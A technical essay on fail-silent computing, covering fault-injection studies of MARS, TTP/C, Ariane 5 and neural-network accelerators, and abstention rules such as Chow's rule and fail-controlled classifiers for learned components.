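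The last row of the table involves two failures, one more than the design allows for. Raising k to 2 would handle that case, but three failures could still defeat the check. The design therefore only approximates the fail-stop ideal, more closely as k grows. It also depends on the network delivering messages uncorrupted and with a known sender. Guaranteeing this would in theory take 2k + 1 independent direct links between each program copy and each storage computer. Engineers instead use checksums, retransmission and digital signatures, which ensure it only with high probability.

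### Cheaper ways to stop

Schneider thought the construction might be too expensive for all but the most demanding applications. It is expensive partly because it makes no assumption about how a computer misbehaves when it fails. Cheaper designs rely on engineering data about how components usually fail.

In a lockstep pair, two processors execute the same instructions, and a circuit compares their outputs in every clock cycle. At the first difference, the circuit blocks the output or resets the pair. Designers often run the second processor a few cycles behind the first, so that a dip in the supply voltage affects them at different points in the program and is less likely to corrupt both in the same way. The comparing circuit also needs testing, because if it is stuck at "equal", the pair works normally until the first error, which the circuit then fails to block.

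Software can make the comparison instead. In the fail-silent nodes of Brasileiro and colleagues, several conventional processors check one another's results by exchanging messages. The processors must also agree on the order of their inputs. If one handled "apply the brakes" before "release the brakes" and another did the reverse, their results would differ, and the node would shut down even though nothing was broken.

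A single processor can also do each calculation twice and compare the answers. This catches a disturbance that affects only one of the two runs, but it takes extra computing time. A checksum lets the receiver discard a message that has changed in transit. Because the error has already left the sender by then, Arlat, Crouzet and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of Physical and Software-Implemented Fault Injection Techniques*, use a wider definition of fail-silent that allows a node to send wrong messages as long as every working receiver can detect and discard them.

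A message with correct content can still do damage if it is sent at the wrong time. On a shared cable, or bus, a faulty node that keeps transmitting (a "babbling idiot") prevents all the others from communicating. In a time-triggered network, where each node may send only in its own fixed time slot, a bus guardian can stop this. The guardian is an extra circuit that connects the node's transmitter to the bus during the node's slot and disconnects it the rest of the time. It does not check whether the content is right. It also needs a reliable time source, because a guardian that shares the node's clock can connect the transmitter at the wrong moment if that clock is faulty.

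### Assumption coverage

All these mechanisms miss some errors, so designers need to know how often a supposedly fail-silent computer fails in some other way. In 1992 David Powell defined a measure for this, assumption coverage. As Freiling and Armknecht restate it, this is the probability that the assumption about a component's behaviour holds in practice, given that the component has failed:

c = Pr(the component behaves as assumed | the component has failed)

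Detection coverage is the share of failures that one mechanism catches. A computer with several overlapping mechanisms can have high assumption coverage even if each mechanism has low detection coverage.

Suppose a computer fails once in 10,000 hours on average, and c is 99%. It then fails without going silent once in a million hours on average. Driscoll writes in *Murphy Was an Optimist*, a set of slides on rare failures, that safety-critical systems usually have to keep the probability of failure per hour below a limit between one in ten million and one in a billion. To reduce this computer's non-silent failures to those rates, c would have to be 99.9% for the loosest limit and 99.999% for the strictest.

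Adding spare computers doesn't solve the problem. A receiver that accepts a message from any of three such computers is much less likely to be left without one, but it has three possible sources of wrong messages. An uncovered failure would occur about once in 330,000 hours on average.

A designer can instead make a weaker assumption. Powell ordered assumptions by which ones imply others. For example, stopping for good is a special case of omitting messages, so the assumption that a failed computer omits messages is at least as likely to hold as the assumption that it stops for good. An assumption that permits any behaviour has a coverage of 100%, but weaker assumptions require more copies of the computer.

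### What happened when researchers damaged a fail-silent computer

Real failures are too rare for researchers to measure assumption coverage directly, so they cause faults on purpose. Arlat and colleagues report one of the most thorough campaigns, on MARS (Maintainable Real-Time System), a distributed computer developed at the Vienna University of Technology. Its designers assumed that every node was fail-silent, so the rest of the system did not have to deal with wrong data. Two nodes ran each program, and a receiver could use either node's results. A third could stand by as a "shadow" and start transmitting if one of the active nodes stopped.

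Each node had three layers of checks. The hardware layer included the processor's own alarms, such as those for an illegal instruction, and a circuit that worked like a bus guardian. The operating system and the compiler added software checks, such as whether a variable was within its range. In the top layer, programs could run each calculation twice and protect their messages with checksums. When any check found an error, the node recorded it and reset itself.

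In the experiments, two nodes ran the same program, which controlled a simulated ball rolling on a tilting plate. The researchers injected faults into one of the two, and another node compared their messages. A wrong message that passed as valid was a violation of fail silence. Laboratories in Sweden, France and Austria used the same set-up with different ways of causing faults. The Swedish group placed a processor in a small vacuum chamber with a radioactive californium source, whose heavy ions flip bits inside the chip. The radiation continued until the node failed, so the results come close to the condition in Powell's definition. For the processor that ran the program, they were:

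| Checks in use, besides hardware and operating system | Errors observed | Violations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,825 | 186 | 2.4% |
| Checksums | 2,877 | 37 | 1.3% |
| Checksums and double calculation | 9,036 | 48 | 0.5% |
| The same, plus a third run with a known answer | 5,016 | 0 | 0% |

For this kind of fault, the assumption coverage in the first three rows is 97.6%, 98.7% and 99.5%. The hardware detected about 70% of the errors in every row, while checksums and double calculation together detected less than 4% in the third. But switching them on removed almost four-fifths of the violations, because they detected errors that all the other checks missed. Arlat and colleagues confirmed their importance by disabling a whole group of hardware checks while leaving checksums and double calculation on, and there were almost no violations.

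The 48 violations in the third row were a surprise, since a passing disturbance should not spoil two successive calculations in the same way. The researchers suspected a "latch-up", a kind of short circuit inside the chip that lasts until someone switches off the power. A latch-up present during both runs could make them give the same wrong answer. The researchers added a third run, with fixed inputs whose correct result they knew. It detected 42 errors, and the violations disappeared. At the earlier rate there would have been about 27 violations, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, adding the third run also changed the software's configuration, and the researchers concede that this could account for the difference. To be sure, they would have needed to trace the processor's behaviour in detail.

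Zero violations in 5,016 errors also cannot establish a coverage much above 99.9%, because a true violation rate of one in 1,700 would still produce no violations about 5% of the time. The brake computer in the earlier example might need a coverage of 99.999%.

The other methods produced fewer violations. Forcing the pins of chips to 0 or 1 caused three violations in 3,266 errors. Bursts of electromagnetic interference caused violations in 1.2% of errors in two campaigns and none in four others, but the results were hard to reproduce because a slight change in voltage could alter them completely. The Austrian group also flipped single bits in the program before loading it. Flips in the instructions caused more violations than flips in the data. Double calculation was especially useful against both because each of the two runs had its own copy of the instructions and data, so one flipped bit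 could affect only one run.

None of the physical methods made a node disturb the bus by sending at the wrong time. The guardian circuit accounted for 5.0% of the detected errors under heavy ions, 11.6% with forced pins and 1.9% with interference. Without it, many of those errors might have disrupted the other nodes. All the percentages depend on the kind of fault, and nobody knows the mix of faults that will occur in service, so they are better for comparing protective mechanisms than for predicting how often a MARS node would fail badly in a vehicle.

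### Signals that some receivers accept and others reject

MARS evolved into the Time-Triggered Architecture, whose communication protocol, TTP, is available on commercial chips called TTP/C controllers. Blanc, Bonastre and Gil tested two versions of the chip in *Dependability assessment of by-wire control systems using fault injection*. Four nodes, connected by two redundant channels, ran a simulation of electronically controlled brakes.

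TTP nodes check one another as well as themselves. Each node keeps a membership list of the nodes it counts as working and sends the list with its data. A node whose list differs from the majority's treats itself as faulty and disconnects. In 3,000 experiments with single faults on the communication lines, the nodes kept a consistent view of the system.

When Blanc and colleagues imitated a babbling node by sending stray pulses while other nodes were receiving, about 2% of the pulses disrupted the messages on both channels, so some single faults came close to being double ones. A check for disagreement with the majority was meant to detect the affected receiver, but it missed the receiver when the pulse came just before its own turn to transmit. The membership check caught those cases, so the system needed both checks.

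These mechanisms depend on all receivers interpreting a signal the same way. A slightly-off-specification signal is so marginal that some receivers accept it and others reject it. Suppose one receiver reads anything above 2.0 volts as a 1, another needs 2.2 volts, and a weak transmitter produces 2.1. Only the first receiver reads a 1, though both are within their tolerances. Timing can cause the same problem, because clocks differ slightly and some nodes start listening a little earlier than others.

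Blanc and colleagues produced such a case by injecting short pulses on both channels at once, at the edge of the listening period. Nodes that had begun listening early received the pulse and then the real message, while the others received only the message. The early version of the chip counted the pulse and the message as two invalid messages. A node may transmit only if it has counted more valid messages than invalid ones. In this small network, none of the four nodes met that condition, and they shut down one after another. A later version of the chip prevents this by counting at most one invalid reception per time slot.

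The researchers simulated marginal voltages by blocking reception at two nodes while a third received normally. The protocol then forced a clean restart, so the nodes did not continue working with conflicting information. TTP's developers have also called for routing all messages through a central hub, which can determine once whether a weak signal is valid and send every receiver the same clean copy.

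A marginal signal also caused the four control computers of a Space Shuttle to disagree. On 13 May 2008, during fuelling for mission STS-124, one computer began to disagree with the other three. Three seconds later the four had split into three groups, and during troubleshooting the last two that agreed began to disagree as well. Driscoll reports that neither the four computers nor the connections between them had a fault. The cause was a cracked diode in a separate box that sent messages to all of them. The crack made the diode act as a capacitor, so the first bits of each message were too weak, and whether a computer could read them depended on its threshold and its place on the cable. The box sent such messages 25 times a second.

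Driscoll concludes that schemes in which computers vote one another out are dangerous, because one marginal signal can cause working computers to expel each other. He prefers self-checking pairs, such as those in the Boeing 777, which shut down only themselves.

### Errors made before the checksum

Blanc and colleagues also injected faults at a point that the protocol does not protect. Before a TTP/C controller can send anything, the node's main processor has to write the data into a memory that the two share. The controller calculates the checksum only afterwards, so if a wrong value enters this memory, the checksum will match the wrong value.

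The researchers forced single data lines to 0 or 1 for between half a microsecond and five microseconds while running a test program that had no data checks of its own. Of the 1,500 faults that forced a line to 0, 55% led to wrong or outdated data that went undetected. Only 12% of the 1,500 faults that forced a line to 1 did so, mainly because these faults more often triggered an alarm in the processor or stopped a task from finishing on time. Almost a quarter of the first group had no effect because the line was already at 0 or nothing depended on it. Among the faults that had an effect, 72% in the first group and 13% in the second led to undetected wrong or outdated data.

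The same network had stayed consistent through 3,000 single faults on its communication lines. A car with these controllers could therefore receive wrong wheel speeds with valid checksums, even though the cable is very well protected. Blanc and colleagues recommend adding error-detecting codes to the data before it goes into the shared memory.

### Ariane 5 and shared design faults

The errors described so far came from hardware, and a second, undamaged copy would usually have given a different output from the faulty one. The first flight of Ariane 5 failed in 1996 because its two inertial units had the same software fault. Both units stopped when the same number conversion failed, and the main computer read one unit's diagnostic data as flight data.

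The value that overflowed was the "horizontal bias", which was stored in a 16-bit integer with a maximum of 32,767. Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, uses the inquiry board's findings to explain how this limit went unnoticed. The developers had considered an overflow improbable. Its likelihood depended on the rocket's planned flight path, but the people responsible deliberately left the Ariane 5 flight path out of the unit's specification because they thought it was not significantly different from the previous rocket's.

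Comparing the two units would have revealed nothing wrong, since they ran the same software on nearly the same measurements. Each unit detected its own error and stopped. Stopping is the right response if a chip in one unit is broken and the other can take over, but here the spare had the same error.

Jézéquel and Meyer argued in 1997 that a better check in the software would probably have prevented the loss. They proposed that programmers state in the code what each routine requires of its inputs, in this case a maximum for the horizontal bias. Garlington was not convinced, noting that the sample check in their own paper would have missed the fault. It tested a number that was already an integer, whereas the conversion that failed started from a floating-point number. It also set no lower limit. More generally, the person who writes a check may be the one who made the original mistake, and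 can repeat it in the check. Garlington has more faith in testing, since the inquiry found that a realistic test of the complete system would have exposed the problem without any change to the code.

No design that compares identical copies can detect a mistake that all the copies share. Schneider's construction relies on the program copies failing independently because they run on different computers. That assumption is reasonable for broken chips, but a mistake in the program is present in all k + 1 copies from the start. They will all send the same wrong request, and the storage computers will accept it, however large k is. Lockstep pairs and identical copies of a neural network have the same limitation.

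Engineers can reduce the problem by having separate teams write different programs for the same task. Airbus flight controls use this approach and have been in service for a long time, apparently without a critical failure. But experiments have shown that separately written programs still tend to fail on some of the same inputs. So if each of two programs fails once in 1,000 demands, engineers cannot assume that they will fail together only once in a million.

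## Does a learned component stop when it fails?

A learned component sometimes stops when its hardware fails, because the processor or the operating system detects an illegal operation and ends the program. A wrong answer from an intact model doesn't trigger these checks, so the component keeps producing output.

### What hardware faults do to a neural network

Researchers study platform failures by injecting faults, as they did with MARS, or by putting a running chip in a particle beam. A beam can deliver the equivalent of a very long period of normal exposure in one experiment. *Testing the robustness of new AI technology for image processing* (De Laune, 2025) describes a test that exposed chips running image networks to the equivalent of 250 million years of atmospheric neutrons.

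A fault can have no effect, stop the program, or change its output. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) also divides wrong outputs into critical ones, which change the network's classification or detections, and tolerable ones, which change only its final numbers.

Four recent studies induced faults in different systems. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) flipped bits in a graphics processor's registers while it ran six small language models, and counted an output as wrong if even one token (a word or part of a word) differed. *Safe-NEureka* (2026) simulated 100,000 faults per scenario in an accelerator, a chip specialised for neural networks. *DOC* (Turco, Bellarmino and colleagues, 2025) put 4,160 lasting bit errors into the weights of a small image classifier. *Proton Irradiation Characterization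 of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (Memon, Graczyk and colleagues, 2026) aimed a proton beam at a circuit board that ran a similar classifier under Linux.

| Study | Target of the faults | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Chai and colleagues | One bit in a register | 78.3% had no effect; the rest caused a stop or a wrong output, mostly stops |
| *Safe-NEureka*, without protection | One memory bit or signal in the accelerator | 6.5% to 7.6% gave a wrong result; most of the others had no effect |
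| Turco and colleagues | One bit in a weight | About 2.2% of the faulty runs changed the predicted class |
| Memon and colleagues | The processor and, in some runs, the circuits around it | Seven stops and two episodes of wrong answers; harmless hits not counted |

The language models mostly stopped because many of the damaged registers held memory addresses. A flipped bit can make an address point outside the program's memory, and the graphics processor then ends the program. Chai and colleagues traced more than 90% of the stops to a few errors of this kind. Arithmetic has no comparable check. In one run, a single flip turned a value of about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷, which is still a valid number, so the program carried on. That flip was in the highest bit of the exponent, the part of a stored number that sets its size. Flips there gave wrong outputs in up to 24% of runs, compared with less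 than 1% for flips in the lowest bits.

When the number of flipped bits increased from one to eight, the share of runs that stopped or gave a wrong output rose from 21.7% to 85.6%. Most of the increase came from stops, possibly because a program that crashes never finishes computing its wrong answer.

The accelerator, by contrast, mostly gave wrong results in *Safe-NEureka* when faults in its controller had a visible effect. The controller steps the chip through the calculation, so faults there might seem the most likely to cause a hang. But a corrupted counter typically reached its final value too soon, so the chip skipped part of the work and delivered the result as usual. In an older beam test, *Experimental evaluation of neutron-induced errors on a multicore RISC-V platform* (2022), a neural network also gave wrong outputs at 3.2 times the average rate for the programs tested, while its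 rate of stops was 54% below average.

These percentages depend heavily on the method. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the individual logic gates of a modern graphics processor and found that most of the resulting bit errors affected more than one bit. Tests that flip one bit at a time may therefore give a wrong estimate of how often a real fault stops the program.

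Designers can turn many of the wrong outputs into stops by checking the network's internal numbers. Turco and colleagues found that nearly all class-changing errors came from faults in the highest exponent bit, which make values enormous. Their method adds up a layer's outputs and halts the calculation if the sum is more than six standard deviations above its normal mean. This caught 98.6% of the runs in which a fault had changed the answer and unnecessarily halted about 1% of the faulty runs. If the two highest scores are close together, the method also runs test images with known answers, much like the third run on MARS. With about 21 such images, it caught 99.67% of the wrong answers. These checks detect damage, so they can't be expected to catch mistakes made by an undamaged network.

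### Wrong answers on schedule

Memon and colleagues recorded the readings of ordinary monitors while a damaged network gave wrong answers. Their classifier processed images in blocks of 100, drawn at random from ten photographs, none of which showed a bird. In one block, the first 61 answers were right and the other 39 were all "bird".

An answer arrived every 23 to 24 milliseconds throughout the block. The program was still running, the operating system's log contained no related error, and both power readings were normal. A memory test had passed just before the block, though it covered only 0.5% of the memory. Neither a timeout on the output nor a watchdog using any of the other signals would have triggered.

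A check for repeated output could have raised an alarm, but the system had not simply frozen, because a stuck output buffer would have repeated the last right answer, "dog". The wrong answers lasted about 0.9 seconds, until a scheduled reload of the accelerator ended the observation. The next block failed to complete, so the damage may eventually have caused a stop, but it is unclear from the records whether the wrong answers and the incomplete block had the same cause.

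Two of the seven stops needed only a restart of the program, four needed a reboot or reset, and one ended after the operators turned off the beam and cycled the power. Comparing the seven stops with the two episodes of wrong answers is a poor guide to how often each occurs, because the researchers could see every stop but had class records for only 62 of the 83 completed blocks and may have missed wrong answers in the rest.

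Wrong answers can also begin after a long period of normal operation. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) tested a spiking network, whose artificial neurons communicate by brief pulses, on recognising handwritten digits. Accuracy started at about 82% and stayed stable in runs of about 20 minutes, but it suddenly fell far lower in two of six runs that lasted about four hours.

### Why a classifier always answers

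A model error needs no damage at all. An ordinary image classifier ends with one score for each class it has learned. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

where z_i is the score for class i, and p_i is usually read as the probability of that class. The program then returns the class with the largest p_i. Any set of scores has a largest value, or several tied for it, so the program always has a class to return. If a classifier that knows ten kinds of animals and vehicles receives a photograph of a bridge, it still returns one of the ten. Even an output of all zeros gives an answer. In the classifier that Memon and colleagues tested, ten equal scores would have produced the first class on the list, "airplane".

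The heartbeat also continues when the detector gives wrong answers. A typical image network performs the same multiplications and additions whatever the picture contains, so a wrong answer takes about as long as a right one. If the detector's output also serves as its heartbeat, each wrong answer restarts the receiver's timer.

*Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues, 2024) contrasts classifiers with railway equipment, whose components exchange data or "I am alive" messages in every cycle. Detecting failure from missing messages works poorly for a classifier because it has no way to omit an answer.

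Their experiments indicate how common such errors can be on working hardware. Three standard classifiers had to distinguish normal network traffic from attacks, and a fifth of the test data came from kinds of attack absent from the training data. The classifiers were wrong in 12% to 24% of cases. The test was deliberately hard, but errors also occur on inputs that resemble the training data. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) distinguishes these from errors on unfamiliar inputs, such as new kinds of object or unusual viewpoints.

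### High confidence far from the training data

Schotschneider and colleagues report that networks tend to make wrong predictions with too much confidence on unfamiliar inputs, rather than giving low probabilities. Zoppi and colleagues cite an earlier result that networks built from piecewise linear functions, which include many common designs, almost always give high confidence on inputs far from the training data.

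A piecewise linear network divides its input space into regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input. An input that moves outwards in a fixed direction eventually enters a region it never leaves, and from then on each score changes at a constant rate. Unless the highest rates are equal, one score's lead over the others grows steadily, and softmax converts that lead into a probability close to 1.

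Suppose there are two classes, and one score exceeds the other by d, which is half the distance from the training data in some suitable unit. The leading probability is then 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

| Distance from the training data | Lead d | Probability of the leading class |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 73% |
| 10 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 20 | 10 | 99.995% |

The formula divides all the probability between the two classes, whether or not the input belongs to either of them.

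Pixel values in a real image have a maximum, so an input cannot move outwards forever, and the argument doesn't prove that every strange photograph will get a confident answer. But it does explain why a high probability is weak evidence that the input is familiar. This is a problem for a designer who wants the component to reject answers whose probability is below some threshold.

### Why identical copies agree

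Lockstep works well against damaged hardware. The accelerator in *Safe-NEureka* can run the same data through both halves of its array of calculating units and repeat the calculation if the results differ. This cut the share of injected faults that caused wrong results by about 96%, from 6.5–7.6% to 0.20–0.25%, but calculations took 70–90% longer.

The comparison does not catch model errors or other design faults that both halves share. If the network's weights give a child in a dark coat a score too low to report, both halves compute the same low score, and the chip sends an empty list.

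Two networks with different designs or training data can disagree about the child, so comparing their outputs can reveal a failure. However, their failures may overlap, as those of separately written programs do. If each network misses one pedestrian in 100, and the second misses half of those the first misses, both miss the same pedestrian in one case in 200, rather than the one in 10,000 expected if their failures were independent.

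### What an empty list means

A pedestrian detector, unlike a classifier, can report nothing. It typically scores many candidate areas of the image and lists only those above a threshold. If a person scores 0.4 and the threshold is 0.5, the detector leaves that person off the list, and the road appears clear to the planner.

An empty list of detected people may mean that the road is empty, that the network missed someone, or that the camera has stopped providing a usable picture. Designers can separate some of these cases by including in every message a signal that the detector is running, the time of the picture, the area the detector could observe, and a list of the people it found there.

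| What has happened | Message sent only when someone is found | List sent in every cycle | List and observed area sent in every cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The road is empty | Nothing | Empty list | Empty list, whole road observed |
| The processor has hung | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| The camera delivers a black picture | Nothing | Empty list | Empty list, no area observed |
| A person stands behind a parked van | Nothing | Empty list | Empty list, area behind the van not observed |
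| The network misses a person in plain view | Nothing | Empty list | Empty list, whole road observed |

If the component sends messages at regular intervals, the receiver can distinguish a hung processor from the other cases because its messages stop. If each message also includes the area observed, the receiver can distinguish a black picture or a hidden person from an empty road. But when the component misses a person in plain view, it sends the same message as it would for an empty road.

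The system has to determine the observed area from something other than the list of people. Software can check the picture for darkness or blockage, and distance measurements can show where a van hides the road behind it. The area should also end where people become too small to detect reliably. For example, a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels shows a person 1.7 m tall as 40 pixels high at 42.5 m. If tests support the detector only for people at least 40 pixels high, the area ends there. A car travelling at 30 m/s covers that distance in 1.4 seconds, so the planner may have to slow the car even though the list is empty.

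Knowing the observed area can greatly change what a planner can infer from an empty list of detections. Suppose one image in 1,000 contains a person, and the detector misses one person in 100 when the view is clear. If the picture is black, an empty list leaves the chance that someone is there at one in 1,000. If the whole road was visible, an empty list lowers that chance to about one in 100,000. The planner can't tell which figure applies without the observed area.

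That remaining chance doesn't shrink much if the next list is also empty. Pictures taken 50 milliseconds apart are almost the same, so a network that misses the child in one will probably miss the child in the next. Detecting such a miss requires evidence from outside the message, such as another kind of sensor or a monitor of the network itself. Few monitors are built for this purpose. Schotschneider and colleagues compare 16 monitoring methods in a table, and only one targets missed objects.

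### What a watchdog timer can catch

A watchdog timer can measure how long a model takes to process each input. Zoppi and colleagues include such timers among the ways to make a classifier omit suspicious answers. If the classifier finishes unusually early, the timer raises an alert, and the system can discard the answer. If the classifier takes too long, the system has no answer when it needs one, which is already an omission.

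They expect a timer to reveal problems in the hardware, the operating system or the virtualisation software, as well as slowdowns caused by other programs on the same computer. It might also catch unusual behaviour in the model, such as an exceptionally long path through a decision tree. The timer works with any classifier and adds almost no computation, but they expect it to omit few answers and let most misclassifications through. Engineers also have to reset its time limits whenever the hardware changes.

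Zoppi and colleagues left the timer out of their experiments because its results would vary too much from one computer to another. Their assessment of it is therefore untested, but the 39 "bird" answers support it, since the time between answers never changed. A timer is likely to be somewhat more informative for models whose running time depends on the input, such as decision trees, but these models can also take longer on a hard input and still answer correctly.

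Timers are useful for detecting hangs, and their position matters. In *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger*, Sotiropoulos, Neu and colleagues (2026) studied a neural network that helps the Belle II particle physics experiment decide which collision data to keep. The system has several successive stages, and each monitored connection normally carries data every 125 nanoseconds. The researchers simulated more than 1.4 million bit flips, then checked the records for connections that had carried no data for over 2 microseconds.

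When faults were spread over the whole design, the original checks, which covered only the network stage and the final output, took 110 microseconds on average to detect a failure. The new checks between stages took 44 microseconds. Under the original checks, 11% of the runs exceeded their time limit with no indication of the cause. The new checks placed all of these runs in other categories, mostly as a stall at a particular connection.

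A silent connection doesn't always identify the faulty stage, because when a later stage stops accepting data, the stages before it have to stop too. In one set of runs, the researchers put faults only into the stage after the network, but in 33% of the runs the check flagged the network's own output connection, so an engineer who replaced the network would have replaced a working part.

The study did not count wrong values as failures, and it injected faults at a rate several orders of magnitude above the real one. Its percentages can therefore be used to compare checks and stages, but not to predict how often the system will hang in service. Sotiropoulos and colleagues also cite a review of 139 papers on the reliability of neural networks, which found that researchers have studied hangs and crashes much less than wrong outputs.

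### Why field records favour hangs

Failures in service would be the best evidence of how often learned components stop compared with how often they are wrong. One possible source is disengagement reports from automated vehicles, which record when the automated system or a safety driver ended automated driving. But these reports are more likely to include a hung computer than a missed pedestrian. A timeout logs the hang automatically, while nobody records the missed pedestrian unless the driver notices the error, another sensor contradicts the detector, or someone later checks the camera recording. If the pedestrian stays on the pavement, the car may drive past without anyone learning of the mistake.

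A count of reported causes will therefore tend to understate perception errors. It can also include false ones, because drivers sometimes intervene as a precaution and the report may then list a perception error that never happened. To compare the two kinds of failure fairly, analysts would need to review a random sample of ordinary driving, including trips on which nobody intervened. They would also need to record whether each output was missing, late or wrong, because a label such as "perception failure" can cover both a detector that crashed and one that kept running but overlooked a person.

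## Can a learned component withhold the answers it would get wrong?

A learned component can withhold an answer that looks likely to be wrong. This is called abstention, or "rejection" in much of the research literature. The abstention may come from the model itself or from software wrapped around it. Other components then have to deal only with a missing answer, as they do when a fail-silent computer fails. But the component has no right answer to compare with, so it has to estimate whether its answer is wrong, and it will let some wrong answers through and withhold some right ones.

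### Chow's rule

In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should abstain to minimize its average loss. Suppose the loss is 1 for an error, 0 for a right answer, and c for an abstention, with c between 0 and 1. If the most probable class has probability p, answering with that class has an average loss of 1 − p, because that is the chance of an error. The classifier should therefore answer if p is above 1 − c and abstain if p is below it.

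With c = 0.2, the component answers only if its top class has a probability above 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this case to point out that the rule doesn't need exact probabilities. Once the probability is known to be above 80%, it makes no difference whether it is 88% or 96%. The value of c depends on the surrounding system, and is low for a train that can brake to a standstill and high for an aircraft that has to keep flying.

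*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives a more general rule for cases where some errors are worse than others. The component finds the answer with the lowest expected loss, and abstains if that loss is greater than the loss for abstaining. Suppose a car's software must label a patch of road "clear" or "person", and the loss is 100 for missing a person, 1 for a false "person", and 0.5 for abstaining. The software should then report "clear" only if the probability of a person is below 0.5%, report "person" if it is above 50%, and abstain in between. An ordinary detector with a threshold of 50% would report "clear" throughout that middle range.

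Chow's rule is optimal only with the true probabilities, which nobody can know exactly in practice, as *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes. A classifier only estimates them. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and co-authors showed that the rule does poorly when the estimates are far off and proposed using several class-related thresholds.

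### Fewer answers, fewer errors

Designers can also choose the threshold by testing. They treat the component as a model that proposes an answer and a rule that decides whether to deliver it, a combination that El-Yaniv and Wiener called a selective classifier. Its answer rate is the share of inputs on which it does not abstain. (The literature calls this "coverage", which has nothing to do with the detection coverage of a fault check.)

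A higher threshold lowers the answer rate and usually also lowers the share of delivered answers that are wrong. Here is an invented test with 1,000 inputs, 70 of which the model gets wrong:

| Threshold | Answer rate | Wrong answers delivered | Wrong share of delivered answers | Right answers withheld | Total cost if c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 70 | 7.0% | 0 | 70 |
| 0.8 | 96% | 45 | 4.7% | 15 | 53 |
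| 0.9 | 90% | 27 | 3.0% | 57 | 47 |
| 0.99 | 70% | 7 | 1.0% | 237 | 67 |

Chow's rule gives a threshold of 0.8, but 0.9 gives a lower total loss because the model is overconfident. Of the 60 answers with a stated probability between 0.8 and 0.9, 18 (30%) were wrong, while the stated probabilities imply an error rate of 10% to 20%. A designer who finds this overconfidence in a test can correct for it by moving the threshold, but only if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones.

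A test can also support a statistical guarantee. If it finds 7 errors among 700 delivered answers, the designer can state with 95% confidence that the true share of errors among delivered answers is below about 1.9%. Supporting a limit of 0.1% would require about 3,000 delivered answers with no errors.

The guarantee holds only if the test inputs and the future inputs are independent samples from the same population. Successive camera pictures are not independent. At 20 pictures a second, 3,000 pictures cover two and a half minutes of one drive. The guarantee also requires the designer to fix the threshold before the test or account for having tried several.

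Even then, the guarantee applies only to the average. Suppose 2% of the delivered answers in the test came from night scenes, and 10% of those were wrong, compared with 0.8% of the rest. The overall share of wrong answers is about 1.0%, but for a car that drives only at night it will be ten times as high.

### Fail-controlled classifiers

Zoppi and colleagues apply this idea to safety-critical systems with what they call fail-controlled classifiers. These aim to turn value failures into omissions, ideally by withholding every wrong answer and no right ones. One of the classifiers in their network-attack test, which used a collection of records called CICIDS18, was a random forest. With a wrapper that could withhold its answers, the results were:

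| | Forest right | Forest wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer delivered | α_w = 73.3% | ε_w = 2.25% | 75.55% |
| Answer withheld | φ_c = 14.4% | φ_m = 10.1% | φ = 24.45% |
| Total | α = 87.67% | ε = 12.33% | 100% |

Without the wrapper, the forest's accuracy is α and its error is ε. The wrapper cut the errors that reach the rest of the system from 12.33% of inputs to a residual error of 2.25%. Its detection coverage, the share of errors it caught (φ_m/ε), was 82%. However, only 41.26% of its abstentions (φ_m/φ) withheld wrong answers, so it also withheld correct answers on 14.4% of all inputs.

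The residual error can make a wrapper look better than it is, because it counts errors as a share of all inputs, including those that got no answer. Of the answers the forest delivered, 3.0% were wrong. The difference is larger for AlexNet, an image network, on the STL-10 image set. A wrapper cut the network's errors from 40.77% to 13.9% of all inputs, but it abstained on more than half of them, and 29% of the delivered answers were still wrong. Abstaining on the same number of images at random would have cut the errors to about 19% of all inputs.

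The wrappers use two kinds of check. An input check is a second classifier that decides whether an input resembles the training data. An output check compares the probability of the top class with a threshold. The combined check abstains if either one raises an alarm. For the random forest on CICIDS18, with a decision tree as the input check, they compare as follows:

| Check | Errors delivered | Abstentions | Right answers withheld | Wrong share of delivered answers |
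|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.33% | 0% | 0% | 12.3% |
| Output, threshold 0.8 | 12.31% | 0.12% | 0.1% | 12.3% |
| Output, threshold fitted to the classifier | 3.90% | 9.71% | 1.3% | 4.3% |
| Input | 2.38% | 23.14% | 13.2% | 3.1% |
| Input and fitted output | 2.25% | 24.45% | 14.4% | 3.0% |

When the fitted output check was used alone, 87% of the answers it withheld were wrong. Adding the input check withholds a further 14.7% of all answers, of which only about one in nine is wrong. By Chow's rule, this is worthwhile only if an error is at least nine times as harmful as an abstention. An error may well be that harmful if it means missing an attack on a railway network, but probably not if the target is an office printer.

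The input check did far better on MetroPT, a dataset from a control system whose failures are air and oil leaks. It cut the error rate of XGBoost, a classifier built from many decision trees, from 12.57% to 0.13%. More than 99% of the answers it withheld were wrong, and it withheld a correct answer for only about 0.07% of all inputs.

### Thresholds and artificial tests

The threshold of 0.8 withheld almost none of the random forest's answers because nearly all of them, right or wrong, had a higher probability. With logistic regression, a simpler model, the same threshold withheld 62% of the answers on the same data. A single decision tree in a later experiment gave every answer a probability of 1, so its output check withheld none. The effect of a fixed threshold therefore depends on the classifier and has to be tested for each one.

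Zoppi and colleagues set the fitted threshold at the value below which 15% of a classifier's probabilities fell on a separate set of data. Every classifier should then have abstained on about 15% of inputs, but the rate on the test data ranged from 3.8% to 21.0%, depending on the classifier and the data. The method also doesn't account for how often the classifier is wrong. If a classifier errs on 1% of inputs and abstains on 15%, at least 14 of every 15 abstentions discard a right answer.

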